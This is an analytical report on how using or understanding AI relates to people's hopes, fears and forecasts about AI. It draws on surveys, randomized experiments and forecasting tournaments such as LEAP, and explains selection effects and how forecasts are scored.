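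The gap is much larger when people are asked about their own prospects. Axios' *AI users see brighter job futures, study says* (2025) describes a September 2025 survey of 1,214 Americans aged 18 to 34 by American University's Sine Institute. Among regular AI users, 44% believed AI would limit their future job opportunities, compared with 71% of those who had never tried it. Regular users may expect as many job losses as everyone else but think knowing how to use AI will help them get one of the remaining jobs. Most people in this age group use chatbots, so those who have never tried AI are probably unusual in other ways too.

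### Who worries about jobs

The Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026) is the largest survey to compare AI users with non-users. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried, treating "somewhat worried" the same as the strongest answer.

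Job loss was the most common worry, at 64%. It worried 54% of people who use AI at work every day and 70% of people who don't use AI at all. The second most common was "cognitive dependency", the fear that people will rely on AI so much that they can no longer think for themselves. It worried 46% of people who use AI at work every day and 62% of people who never use it at work.

Worry about job loss also rises with education. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more likely to be worried than people with a high school education or less. Educated people use AI more, but this finding can be consistent with the lower worry among daily users if, at each level of education, the people who use AI worry less.

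Differences in education probably make the gap in worry between users and non-users look a little smaller than it is among people with the same education. Suppose the share of people with postgraduate degrees is 20 points higher among daily users than among non-users, and the share with a high school education or less is 20 points lower. Education alone would then make daily users about two points more likely to worry, but they are actually 16 points less likely.

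The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* interprets the gap as an effect of use: "Hands-on experience seems to take the edge off the fear." Anthropic also suggests that experience may build useful skills or reveal AI's limitations, but says there are many possible explanations.

In Anthropic's survey, the about 6% of Americans who used AI every day for both work and personal life were less worried than the public about all 20 harms listed, including surveillance and terrorism. Experience with AI is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because drafting emails with a chatbot teaches people almost nothing about whether terrorists will misuse AI. These users also trusted every institution in the survey more than other people did, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of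 the public. Anthropic thinks their lower worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

Worry may also keep some people from using AI, while a lack of worry may lead others to rely on it. About a fifth of the 56% who worried about cognitive dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of the other 44%. So roughly 43% of the people who expected significant disruption worried about dependency, compared with 60% of everyone else.

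Anthropic also asked how well AI could do 14 workplace tasks today. Three-quarters of Americans rated it at least as good as humans at research, and 44% said the same of service and support. Yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even for research and data analysis, so people can think AI is capable without welcoming it. Anthropic published the capability ratings only for the public as a whole, so they can't show whether daily users rate AI more highly.

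### Using AI and understanding it

Someone can use AI every day without knowing how it works, and the two kinds of familiarity may affect people differently. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were generally more inclined to use it. Most people in each of four surveys predicted the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed at an insurance company said they would target new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

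In one study, 1,006 US adults answered 25 questions about AI. They then said whether they would rather have a human or AI do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or coming up with a funny story. Those who knew less about AI leaned more towards AI, with a correlation of about −0.32 between knowledge and preference for AI.

Tully and colleagues explain this by a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a language model works may be astonished that a computer can write a joke, and so want to use it, while someone who knows that the model has learned patterns from a vast amount of text is less amazed. Two results support this explanation. People who knew less were more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", and this accounted for part of their preference for AI. For tasks that did not seem to need human qualities such as emotion or a sense of humour,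 people who knew more were keener to have AI do them.

But being keen to use AI differs from being hopeful about it. In a separate study of 1,000 people, those who knew more about AI rated it as more capable and were less afraid of its effects on humanity, but they also felt less awe and were slightly less receptive to AI products. All these links were weak. The correlation was about −0.07 for receptivity and about −0.21 for awe, which was the strongest.

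Use and understanding can therefore have opposite effects on attitudes to AI. Suppose a florist starts asking a chatbot for verses to print on condolence cards, and likes them so much that she soon uses it every day. Then she takes a course on language models. She learns that the chatbot feels no sympathy when it produces the verses, and she goes back to writing the cards herself. But she also learns how much else AI can do, and she fears it less. Using the chatbot made her keener on AI and understanding it made her less keen, so a pollster who counted both as "familiarity" could find no overall link with attitudes, even though each had changed hers.

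The measure of receptivity in that study of 1,000 people also mixes the two scales, because it averages agreement with four statements. One is a forecast of impact, that AI products will profoundly change the respondent's daily life within three to five years. The others are that such products make life easier, that they have more benefits than drawbacks, and that companies using AI deserve as much trust as other companies. A low average could mean that a person expects little change, or that they expect a lot of change and dislike it.

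Tully and colleagues used the same statements to compare 27 countries. In countries with lower AI literacy, more people agreed with each statement, including the one about profound change. But the team measured a country's AI literacy by indicators such as AI jobs, online courses and programming activity, which describe its specialists better than its general population.

It is also unclear whether people who know less about AI use chatbots more. In another of the studies, 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, and those who scored lower on knowledge of AI reported more use overall. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) accepts that result but reanalyses each kind of tool separately. The link was weakest for text tools such as ChatGPT. It was stronger for the other kinds, which include image generators and health apps, but there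 it was mostly a link with whether people had used the tool at all.

### A gap that use did not create

AI users and non-users can differ widely in their forecasts even if using AI changes nobody's mind. Suppose half of a population is enthusiastic about technology, and 60% of the enthusiasts use AI, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that 70% of the enthusiasts and 30% of the others expect rapid progress, whether or not they use AI. Then 60% of users would expect rapid progress, compared with about 43% of non-users.

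| Group | People | Expect rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts who use AI | 300 | 210 |
| Others who use AI | 100 | 30 |
| Enthusiasts who don't use AI | 200 | 140 |
| Others who don't use AI | 400 | 120 |

Of the 400 users, 240 (60%) expect rapid progress, compared with 260 of the 600 non-users (43%). This 17-point gap is about as wide as the one in worry about job loss in the Anthropic Public Record. It is entirely a selection effect, because enthusiasm leads people both to use AI and to expect more from it.

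If enthusiasm for technology explains the whole gap between AI users and non-users, a pollster who measured it could compare equally enthusiastic people and would find no gap. Most pollsters instead record age, sex and education, and adjusting for these removes the gap only to the extent that they predict enthusiasm. A retired teacher who loves gadgets has the same age, sex and education as many people who don't. The same problem affects the finding that the Claude users who delegate most are the most optimistic about their work.

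Selection can also create misleading trends. Suppose AI spreads until 80% of the enthusiasts and 40% of the others use it, while everyone's expectations stay the same. The share of users who expect rapid progress falls from 60% to 57% because users now include more people who were never enthusiastic. The share among non-users also falls, from 43% to 40%, because many enthusiasts have left that group. The share across the whole population stays at 50%, but someone who looked only at the two groups would conclude that people had become less likely to expect rapid progress.

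### What happens when researchers decide who uses AI

An experiment avoids this problem by assigning AI use at random. Noy and Zhang (2023) ran one shortly after the release of ChatGPT and reported it in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They paid college-educated professionals, including marketers, managers and data analysts, to do two writing tasks from their line of work. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups made the same effort. About 70% of the ChatGPT group had never used it before.

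Afterwards, everyone answered three questions on scales from 1 to 10. Noy and Zhang's later version of the paper, with 453 participants, gives these results:

- Worry about AI replacing workers in their occupation was 0.27 standard deviations higher in the ChatGPT group.
- Optimism that AI would make workers in their occupation more productive was 0.38 standard deviations higher.
- Overall optimism about future advances in AI was 0.21 standard deviations higher.

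These effects are modest. A difference of 0.27 standard deviations means the average person in the ChatGPT group was more worried than about 61% of the other group. Worry and excitement rose together, as they would if people had mainly come to expect a bigger impact. If Noy and Zhang had asked only the third question, they would have found a small increase in optimism and missed the increase in worry.

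In the working paper, Noy and Zhang could not yet say whether these effects lasted. In the later version, they report that the effects had disappeared two weeks after the experiment and were still absent after two months. They interpret the effects as reactions to encountering the technology for the first time. They also suggest that the other group may have caught up, since ChatGPT was becoming famous at the time.

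However, the follow-ups can't show how regular use affects people's hope or worry. After two months, 42% of the ChatGPT group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the other group. Even if regular use raised a person's worry by half a standard deviation, this 15-point gap in use would make the groups differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. An experiment of this size would almost certainly not detect that difference.

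Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran a similar experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. All had ChatGPT accounts, though only 30% used it at least once a week. Participants improved an email, judged two opposing arguments and answered questions about a difficult text. A random half were told to use ChatGPT, and the rest were told not to.

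Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that people like them would benefit or that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. Using ChatGPT did not change how likely they thought they were to lose their job in the next five years, either to technology or to someone with better technical skills.

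These results seem to conflict with the increased worry that Noy and Zhang found, but the experiments differed. Noy and Zhang asked about workers in the participant's occupation, while Haslberger and colleagues asked about the participant's own job. A marketer could conclude that AI threatens marketers but not her own job. Noy and Zhang also chose occupations that involve a lot of writing, and most of their participants were seeing what ChatGPT could do for the first time.

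The average in the British experiment may also combine opposite reactions. Among people without a degree, 14% of those who used ChatGPT feared losing their job to someone with better technical skills, compared with 6% of those who worked without it. Among graduates, the shares were 8% with ChatGPT and 11% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Haslberger and colleagues compared many subgroups, so this result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Still, using ChatGPT could plausibly reassure people who feel able to keep up and alarm people who don't.

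Both experiments gave people less than about an hour with AI and used models that are now very old. More recent evidence covers eight weeks but has no comparison group. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) surveyed 124 employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after they used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, in a 2025 trial.

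The employees found Copilot somewhat less useful than they had expected. Their average rating fell from 3.85 to about 3.6 out of 5. Concern about accuracy also fell, from about three-quarters of them to 44%, but concern about jobs or skills rose from about 17% to 44%. The rise was steepest among the 21 people whose overall view of Copilot had worsened, from one person before the trial to ten afterwards. Disappointment with a tool evidently doesn't stop people from worrying about its effects. However, the category includes fears of losing skills and relying too much on AI, so it doesn't show how many employees expected job losses.

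Shoghli and colleagues also found that 13 of the 19 most enthusiastic employees became less enthusiastic, while 14 of the 35 sceptics became more positive about Copilot. Experience with the tool may have corrected both groups' views, but some of this change would have happened anyway, since people who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones the next time. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of using Copilot from that of eight weeks of news and office conversation.

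Using AI can change how people feel about it, at least for an hour. None of these studies measured when people expected AI to reach a given level of ability, so they don't show whether using it makes anyone expect faster progress. Researchers could test this by giving a random subset of non-users a current AI system for several months and tracking the dated forecasts, hopes and fears of all the non-users.

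### More use without more excitement

If using AI simply made people more optimistic, Americans should have become more excited about it as use spread. Pew Research Center has asked them about their excitement and concern since 2021, with slightly different wording in the first survey.

| Date | More excited | Equally both | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
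| July–August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, according to Gottfried and colleagues, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 11% to 9%. Rounding and sampling error could explain much of that two-point fall, but excitement clearly did not rise with use.

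Over these two years, the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer US jobs rose by seven points, while the share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%. Americans came to expect a larger impact on jobs without becoming more hopeful about AI. Young adults are also evidence against the idea that using AI makes people more optimistic, since they use chatbots heavily and are especially pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

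Still, using AI could make individuals more optimistic while the national figure falls. Suppose using AI always makes people 10 points more likely to be mainly excited. In 2024, that might mean 18% of users and 8% of non-users are mainly excited, or about 11% nationally. If bad news about AI lowers both figures by four points by 2026, to 14% and 4%, the national figure falls to about 9%, even though half the country now uses AI and the effect of using it hasn't changed.

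News and conversation could plausibly matter this much. The largest change in Pew's series came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points. ChatGPT had only just appeared, and in 2023 only 18% of adults had ever used it, so most of the newly concerned had probably heard about it without trying it. Information alone can also change people's forecasts. Hiring Lab describes an experiment in the US and Japan in which people revised their own forecasts after seeing expert estimates of how many jobs generative AI could replace, and were more likely to revise longer-range forecasts.

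## Whether familiar people forecast AI more accurately

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing how accurately ordinary chatbot users and non-users forecast AI. The closest evidence compares AI experts with the public and with skilled forecasters who have no special knowledge of AI. The experts' forecasts about AI have usually been closer to the truth. But AI advanced faster than nearly everyone predicted, so the experts may have scored better just because they expected more progress than the others did, without being able to tell which advances were coming.

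### How researchers score forecasts

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose frequent chatbot users give each of ten advances in AI a 70% chance of happening, and non-users give each one 40%. If eight of the ten happen, the users are off by 0.3 eight times and by 0.7 twice, so their average squared error is 0.17, compared with 0.32 for the non-users. If only three happen, the users' error is 0.37 and the non-users' is 0.22. The table adds a third group, who give 60% to the advances that happen and 20% to those that don't.

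| Group | Score if eight happen | Score if three happen |
|---|---|---|
| Users (70% for every event) | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Non-users (40% for every event) | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| People who can tell the events apart (60% or 20%) | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Neither the users nor the non-users distinguish more likely events from less likely ones, because each group assigns a single probability to all the events. The users score better than the non-users if six or more events happen and worse if five or fewer do, so a better score may reflect only a higher general expectation of progress. The third group scores well in both cases, though it expects less progress overall than the users do.

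Adding more events doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because advances in AI tend to happen together. One better training method could improve AI at maths, programming and science in the same year. A hundred forecasts about those subjects might then succeed or fail for the same reason, and the group with the highest expectations would look right on all of them.

Many questions ask for a number instead, such as the share of US work hours in which people will use AI in 2030. Forecasters usually answer these with quantiles. A 25th percentile forecast is a number that the forecaster thinks the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and the median is one that the result is equally likely to fall above or below. The quantile score, also called pinball loss, gives each of these numbers a penalty. If *t* is the quantile written as a decimal, *q* the forecast and *y* the result, the penalty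 is:

- *t* × (*y* − *q*) if the result is above the forecast
- (1 − *t*) × (*q* − *y*) if the result is below it

Suppose a forecaster gives 9%, 18% and 28% as her 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile, and the result is 20%. Her penalties are 2.75, 1 and 2, or about 1.9 on average. If the result were 40%, her average penalty would be 9.25. At the 25th percentile, the penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount. At the 75th percentile, guessing too low gets the larger penalty, by the same ratio. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

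The quantile score can also favour the group with higher forecasts, whatever its reasons for them. If one group's median is 10% and another's is 18%, the second group gets the smaller penalty on its median whenever the result is above 14%.

### Experts and the public on the same questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks experts and the public for AI forecasts that researchers can score. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys, which included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

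LEAP also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate prediction records, mostly from a US government tournament on world events, and 1,400 members of the public. The institute recruited most of the public group from people who had been especially engaged in its earlier studies on an online research platform, and weighted their answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. Weighting doesn't correct for differences in curiosity or patience between people who volunteer for long forecasting surveys and everyone else, so the rest of the public may forecast quite differently.

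Experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. The median expert thought that by the end of 2030 the best AI system would solve 75% of FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. The median member of the public thought it would solve 50%. The median expert also expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. Experts gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, while the public gave 22%.

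Individual forecasts from experts and the public overlapped a great deal. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. This would mean that the expert expects faster progress in about 58 of 100 pairs.

Ignorance of what AI could already do probably explains little of the gap, because LEAP gave everyone the same background information. For example, before forecasting FrontierMath scores, all participants read that the best system had solved 19% of the problems by April 2025, but they disagreed about how quickly that figure would rise. Likewise, Anthropic's staff and the US public agreed about AI's present abilities but not about its future ones.

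However, the gap is weak evidence about the effect of using AI. Experts differ from the public in education, occupation and other ways, and more than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy researchers. The forecasts of this group differed little from those of the computer scientists and AI company employees, who presumably have more direct contact with AI systems. The superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their accuracy rather than their knowledge of AI, expected only slightly less progress than the experts. They also spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public. People who put effort into forecasting and have practice at it may therefore make forecasts similar to those of people with careers in AI.

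### Forecasting skill among the public

Murphy and colleagues considered whether the public expected less progress than experts did because some participants were careless or misunderstood the questions. Some of the public sample had accuracy scores from other studies, so the researchers could check whether better forecasters gave different answers about AI. If carelessness explained the gap, the more accurate members of the public should have given forecasts closer to those of the experts.

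Familiar people didn't consistently forecast AI more accurately. The correlations between people's earlier accuracy and their AI forecasts ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, depending on the question, and even the strongest explains only about 7% of the variation in forecasts. People who had been less accurate expected faster progress on AI-discovered drugs, self-driving taxis, AI's electricity use and whether AI would help solve a famous mathematical problem. But people who had been more accurate expected more investment in AI and more people using it for companionship.

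This analysis measures forecasting skill, not AI use. It shows that good forecasters in the public sample did not generally expect more or less from AI than poor ones. The institute does not appear to have published a comparison of how accurately AI users and non-users forecast, or a ranking of LEAP's participants by accuracy. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, which covers a survey from late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute was still looking forward to identifying its most accurate forecasters.

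### Forecasts and events so far

Most of LEAP's questions have not formally closed, but actual results have already passed several of the forecasts. The table combines the early surveys with the late 2025 survey and the April–May 2026 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A dash means the institute's main reports don't give the public's figure.

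| Question | Median expert | Median member of the public | Events so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | 50% | 98% on a harder set of problems |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% | No comparable new figure |
| Best score on hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% | — | 33% |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
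| Chance that AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | — | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

The experts' and the public's median FrontierMath forecasts were almost certainly too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. This isn't the official result, because LEAP's question covers only the Tier 1 to 3 problems that existed in April 2025. But a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems should do at least as well on the easier ones. If the official result is 95%, the experts' median forecast will be much more accurate than the public's, with a penalty of 10 rather than 22.5. The most accurate forecasters would be those who, like 23% of experts, expected AI to solve at least 90% of the problems.

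#### Hours of work

The forecasts about work hours are much harder to judge. A prediction-market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*, lists the experts' earlier medians as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. LEAP had told participants that the current figure was about 2%, based on an early version of a study by Bick and colleagues. The revised version gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right, the share had already reached the experts' 2025 forecast before they made it, and a forecaster who sensibly started from 2% could score badly because the figure LEAP supplied was too low.

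More recent surveys don't settle the question either, because they measure how many workers use AI or how much time it saves them, rather than the share of work hours it assists. In the summer of 2026, Lazer and colleagues found that 45% of US workers used AI regularly for their jobs. If those workers used it during 22% of their hours, AI would assist about 10% of all work hours, which is the public's forecast for 2030. If they used it during 40% of their hours, it would assist 18%, which is the experts' forecast.

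#### Programming

Experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the official result would be at least that high.

However, the test contained only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment under the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The increase from one problem to five is modest evidence about AI's general progress or about who can predict it, even though it is large as a percentage.

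METR, which tested how AI affected programmers' speed, also measures how long a software task AI can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, and a model's "time horizon" is the longest task length at which it reaches a given success rate. When LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

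The groups gave similar answers to this question but very different answers about when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public's answers to the two questions imply that the time horizon will double about every seven years after 2026, while the experts' answers imply about every three years and the superforecasters' about every year and a half.

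All three forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, though this refers to tasks that AI completes half the time. If the trend holds, every group will have expected too little progress, and the public will be furthest off. The groups that expected more progress would again be more accurate.

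Cotra's own forecast shows that close familiarity with a benchmark doesn't prevent this error. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. She started from the historical trend and raised her estimate slightly in case progress was speeding up. Within two months METR, where she now works, estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

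She also warns against taking the new estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few very long tasks to measure the best models well. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. With estimates this uncertain, ranking the groups by whether they said 3, 3.4 or 3.5 hours makes little sense.

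#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven unsolved problems in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about them in August and September 2025, when mathematicians had solved only one. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, on November 20, 2026, found with Claude's help. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

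The event fits the question, which is whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. Any score is provisional for now, because when the event officially counts depends on what LEAP accepts as a solution. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before considering a prize, so if LEAP follows the prize, the question can't close before late 2028.

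If the proof counts as a success, the median expert's forecast of 60% for 2040 has a Brier score of 0.16. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, for scores below 0.04, and another quarter gave less than 30%, for scores above 0.49.

This was also one of the questions on which members of the public with worse forecasting records expected faster progress, so the proof slightly favours their forecasts. They may have known something about mathematics that the better forecasters didn't, but more likely they gave higher probabilities to dramatic events in general, and this one happened. A single event can't show which explanation is right.

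#### Changing one's mind

Forecasters can also improve by learning from their errors. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

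The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts in nine months, while the public's gap with the experts widened slightly. Perhaps the superforecasters and experts followed AI news more closely than the public did, or were more willing to revise their forecasts. Nobody will know until 2040 whether the revisions made those forecasts more accurate.

Some of LEAP's questions may never provide a fair test, because the answer depends on what the panel believes. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Someone who shares the panel's outlook has an advantage on such a question even if the panel is wrong about AI. The experts' 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030 has the same problem, because they were forecasting how panellists would later describe the world. The institute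 corrected its description of that result after readers objected. A comparison of AI users and non-users should leave these questions out.

### Whether expertise helped in an earlier tournament

The best published evidence on subject knowledge and accuracy comes from an older Forecasting Research Institute project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results.

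Four of the results concerned AI's performance on tests. Three used the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

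| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts forecast all four results more accurately than superforecasters did, but both groups were far too pessimistic about AI progress. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event, the experts' probabilities have a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters' have 0.82, where lower is better. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

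These figures can't show whether the experts were better at telling advances that would happen from those that wouldn't, because all four happened. To test that, the institute would also need forecasts of advances that didn't happen. Both groups thought the QuALITY result was the most likely of the four and the gold medal the least likely.

The climate results suggest that the experts succeeded at least partly because they expected more progress. They were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, but progress fell short of both groups' forecasts, and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual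 amount was 0.01 million.

Experts in each field may expect their own technology to advance quickly, a tendency that made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. But the AI and climate experts were mostly different people, and a handful of questions can't establish a general rule. AI experts might also have had good reasons for their higher forecasts, while climate experts did not.

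The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts working within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Members of the public did much worse. The institute also collected forecasts from a sample of educated people, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. Lack of specialist knowledge probably wasn't their main problem, since the superforecasters kept up with the experts without it. Practice with probabilities, effort and incentives may have mattered more. But this result covers every subject in the tournament, so the public's disadvantage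 on AI alone could be larger or smaller.

Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, were at least as accurate as the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend. People who use AI often could in principle have an advantage if they notice the trend in their own work, but anyone can extend a published trend without using AI.

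### Capabilities and consequences

Knowing AI well may help people forecast its capabilities more than its impact. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best record on AI predicted technical progress well because they took steady upward trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Their forecasts about politics and culture were worse. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents but got most of the political and cultural developments wrong.

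Writers tend to remember an essay like that because its technical predictions came true, which makes AI specialists look like better forecasters than they are. An article about great forecasters would be unlikely to feature an equally knowledgeable person who predicted a plateau. Comparing the two kinds of prediction within the essay is more informative, because the same person made both while expecting rapid progress overall.

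Research on economists supports the distinction. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI would advance.

Frequent users might therefore forecast AI's abilities better and could still be wrong about jobs. Accuracy on short-term questions also can't settle disputes about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of global catastrophe by 2100.

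### A test for ordinary users

LEAP could easily start answering this question by asking its public participants how often they use AI and which products, then comparing their scores on later surveys. But these participants are volunteers, and probably include few people who avoid technology. A better study would recruit users and non-users from a random sample of the population. It would measure AI use from product data where people consented, test their knowledge of AI and ask about their occupation, so that researchers could analyse each kind of familiarity separately. It would also measure enthusiasm for technology and accuracy on questions unrelated to AI, since either could make users' forecasts differ from non-users'.

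The participants would need questions that high expectations alone don't help them answer, such as which of two advances will come first. For example, researchers could ask whether an AI system will keep a small firm's accounts for three months without a serious error before a robot clears the table in a kitchen it has never seen. Someone who thinks AI will do everything soon still has to choose. If users picked the right answer in 65% of pairs and non-users in 55%, users would have better discrimination, however fast AI had advanced.

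The number and variety of pairs would matter as much as the number of people. With 40 pairs, chance alone would typically move one person's result by about eight percentage points. Averaging over 500 people in each group would remove most of that error, but not the error from which pairs were chosen. If 30 of the pairs involved programming, the study would mostly show whether users can forecast AI's progress in programming.

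Participants should also give probabilities that specific events will happen by a set date, so that researchers can measure calibration and directional bias. Some of these events should involve progress in other technologies, such as a drop in the cost of hydrogen. If frequent AI users gave higher probabilities to progress of every kind, their AI forecasts would probably reflect general optimism about technology rather than what they had learned from chatbots.

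A random half of the participants could see AI's current results before each forecast, as everyone in LEAP does. If users forecast more accurately than non-users only in the half that didn't see these results, their advantage would be knowing what AI can already do, which anyone could learn from a short paragraph. If users were also more accurate in the half that saw the results, they would have to know something more, such as which kinds of task tend to improve quickly. Without the results, users who misjudge AI's present abilities from the tools they use might even do worse than non-users.

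To learn whether using AI improves forecasts, researchers would also have to give an AI system to some randomly chosen non-users and compare their scores with those of the other non-users. Otherwise, users could forecast better because of other differences between people who choose to use AI and people who don't.

The study should run for several years, because nearly all the existing evidence comes from a period when AI beat expectations. If progress slowed in 2028, people who had expected little would have better Brier scores. Forecasts for 2030, including those of Anthropic's staff, can't be scored yet, but questions that close every few months would let researchers compare fast and slow periods. If familiar people forecast more accurately in both, their advantage would be much harder to explain by high expectations alone.
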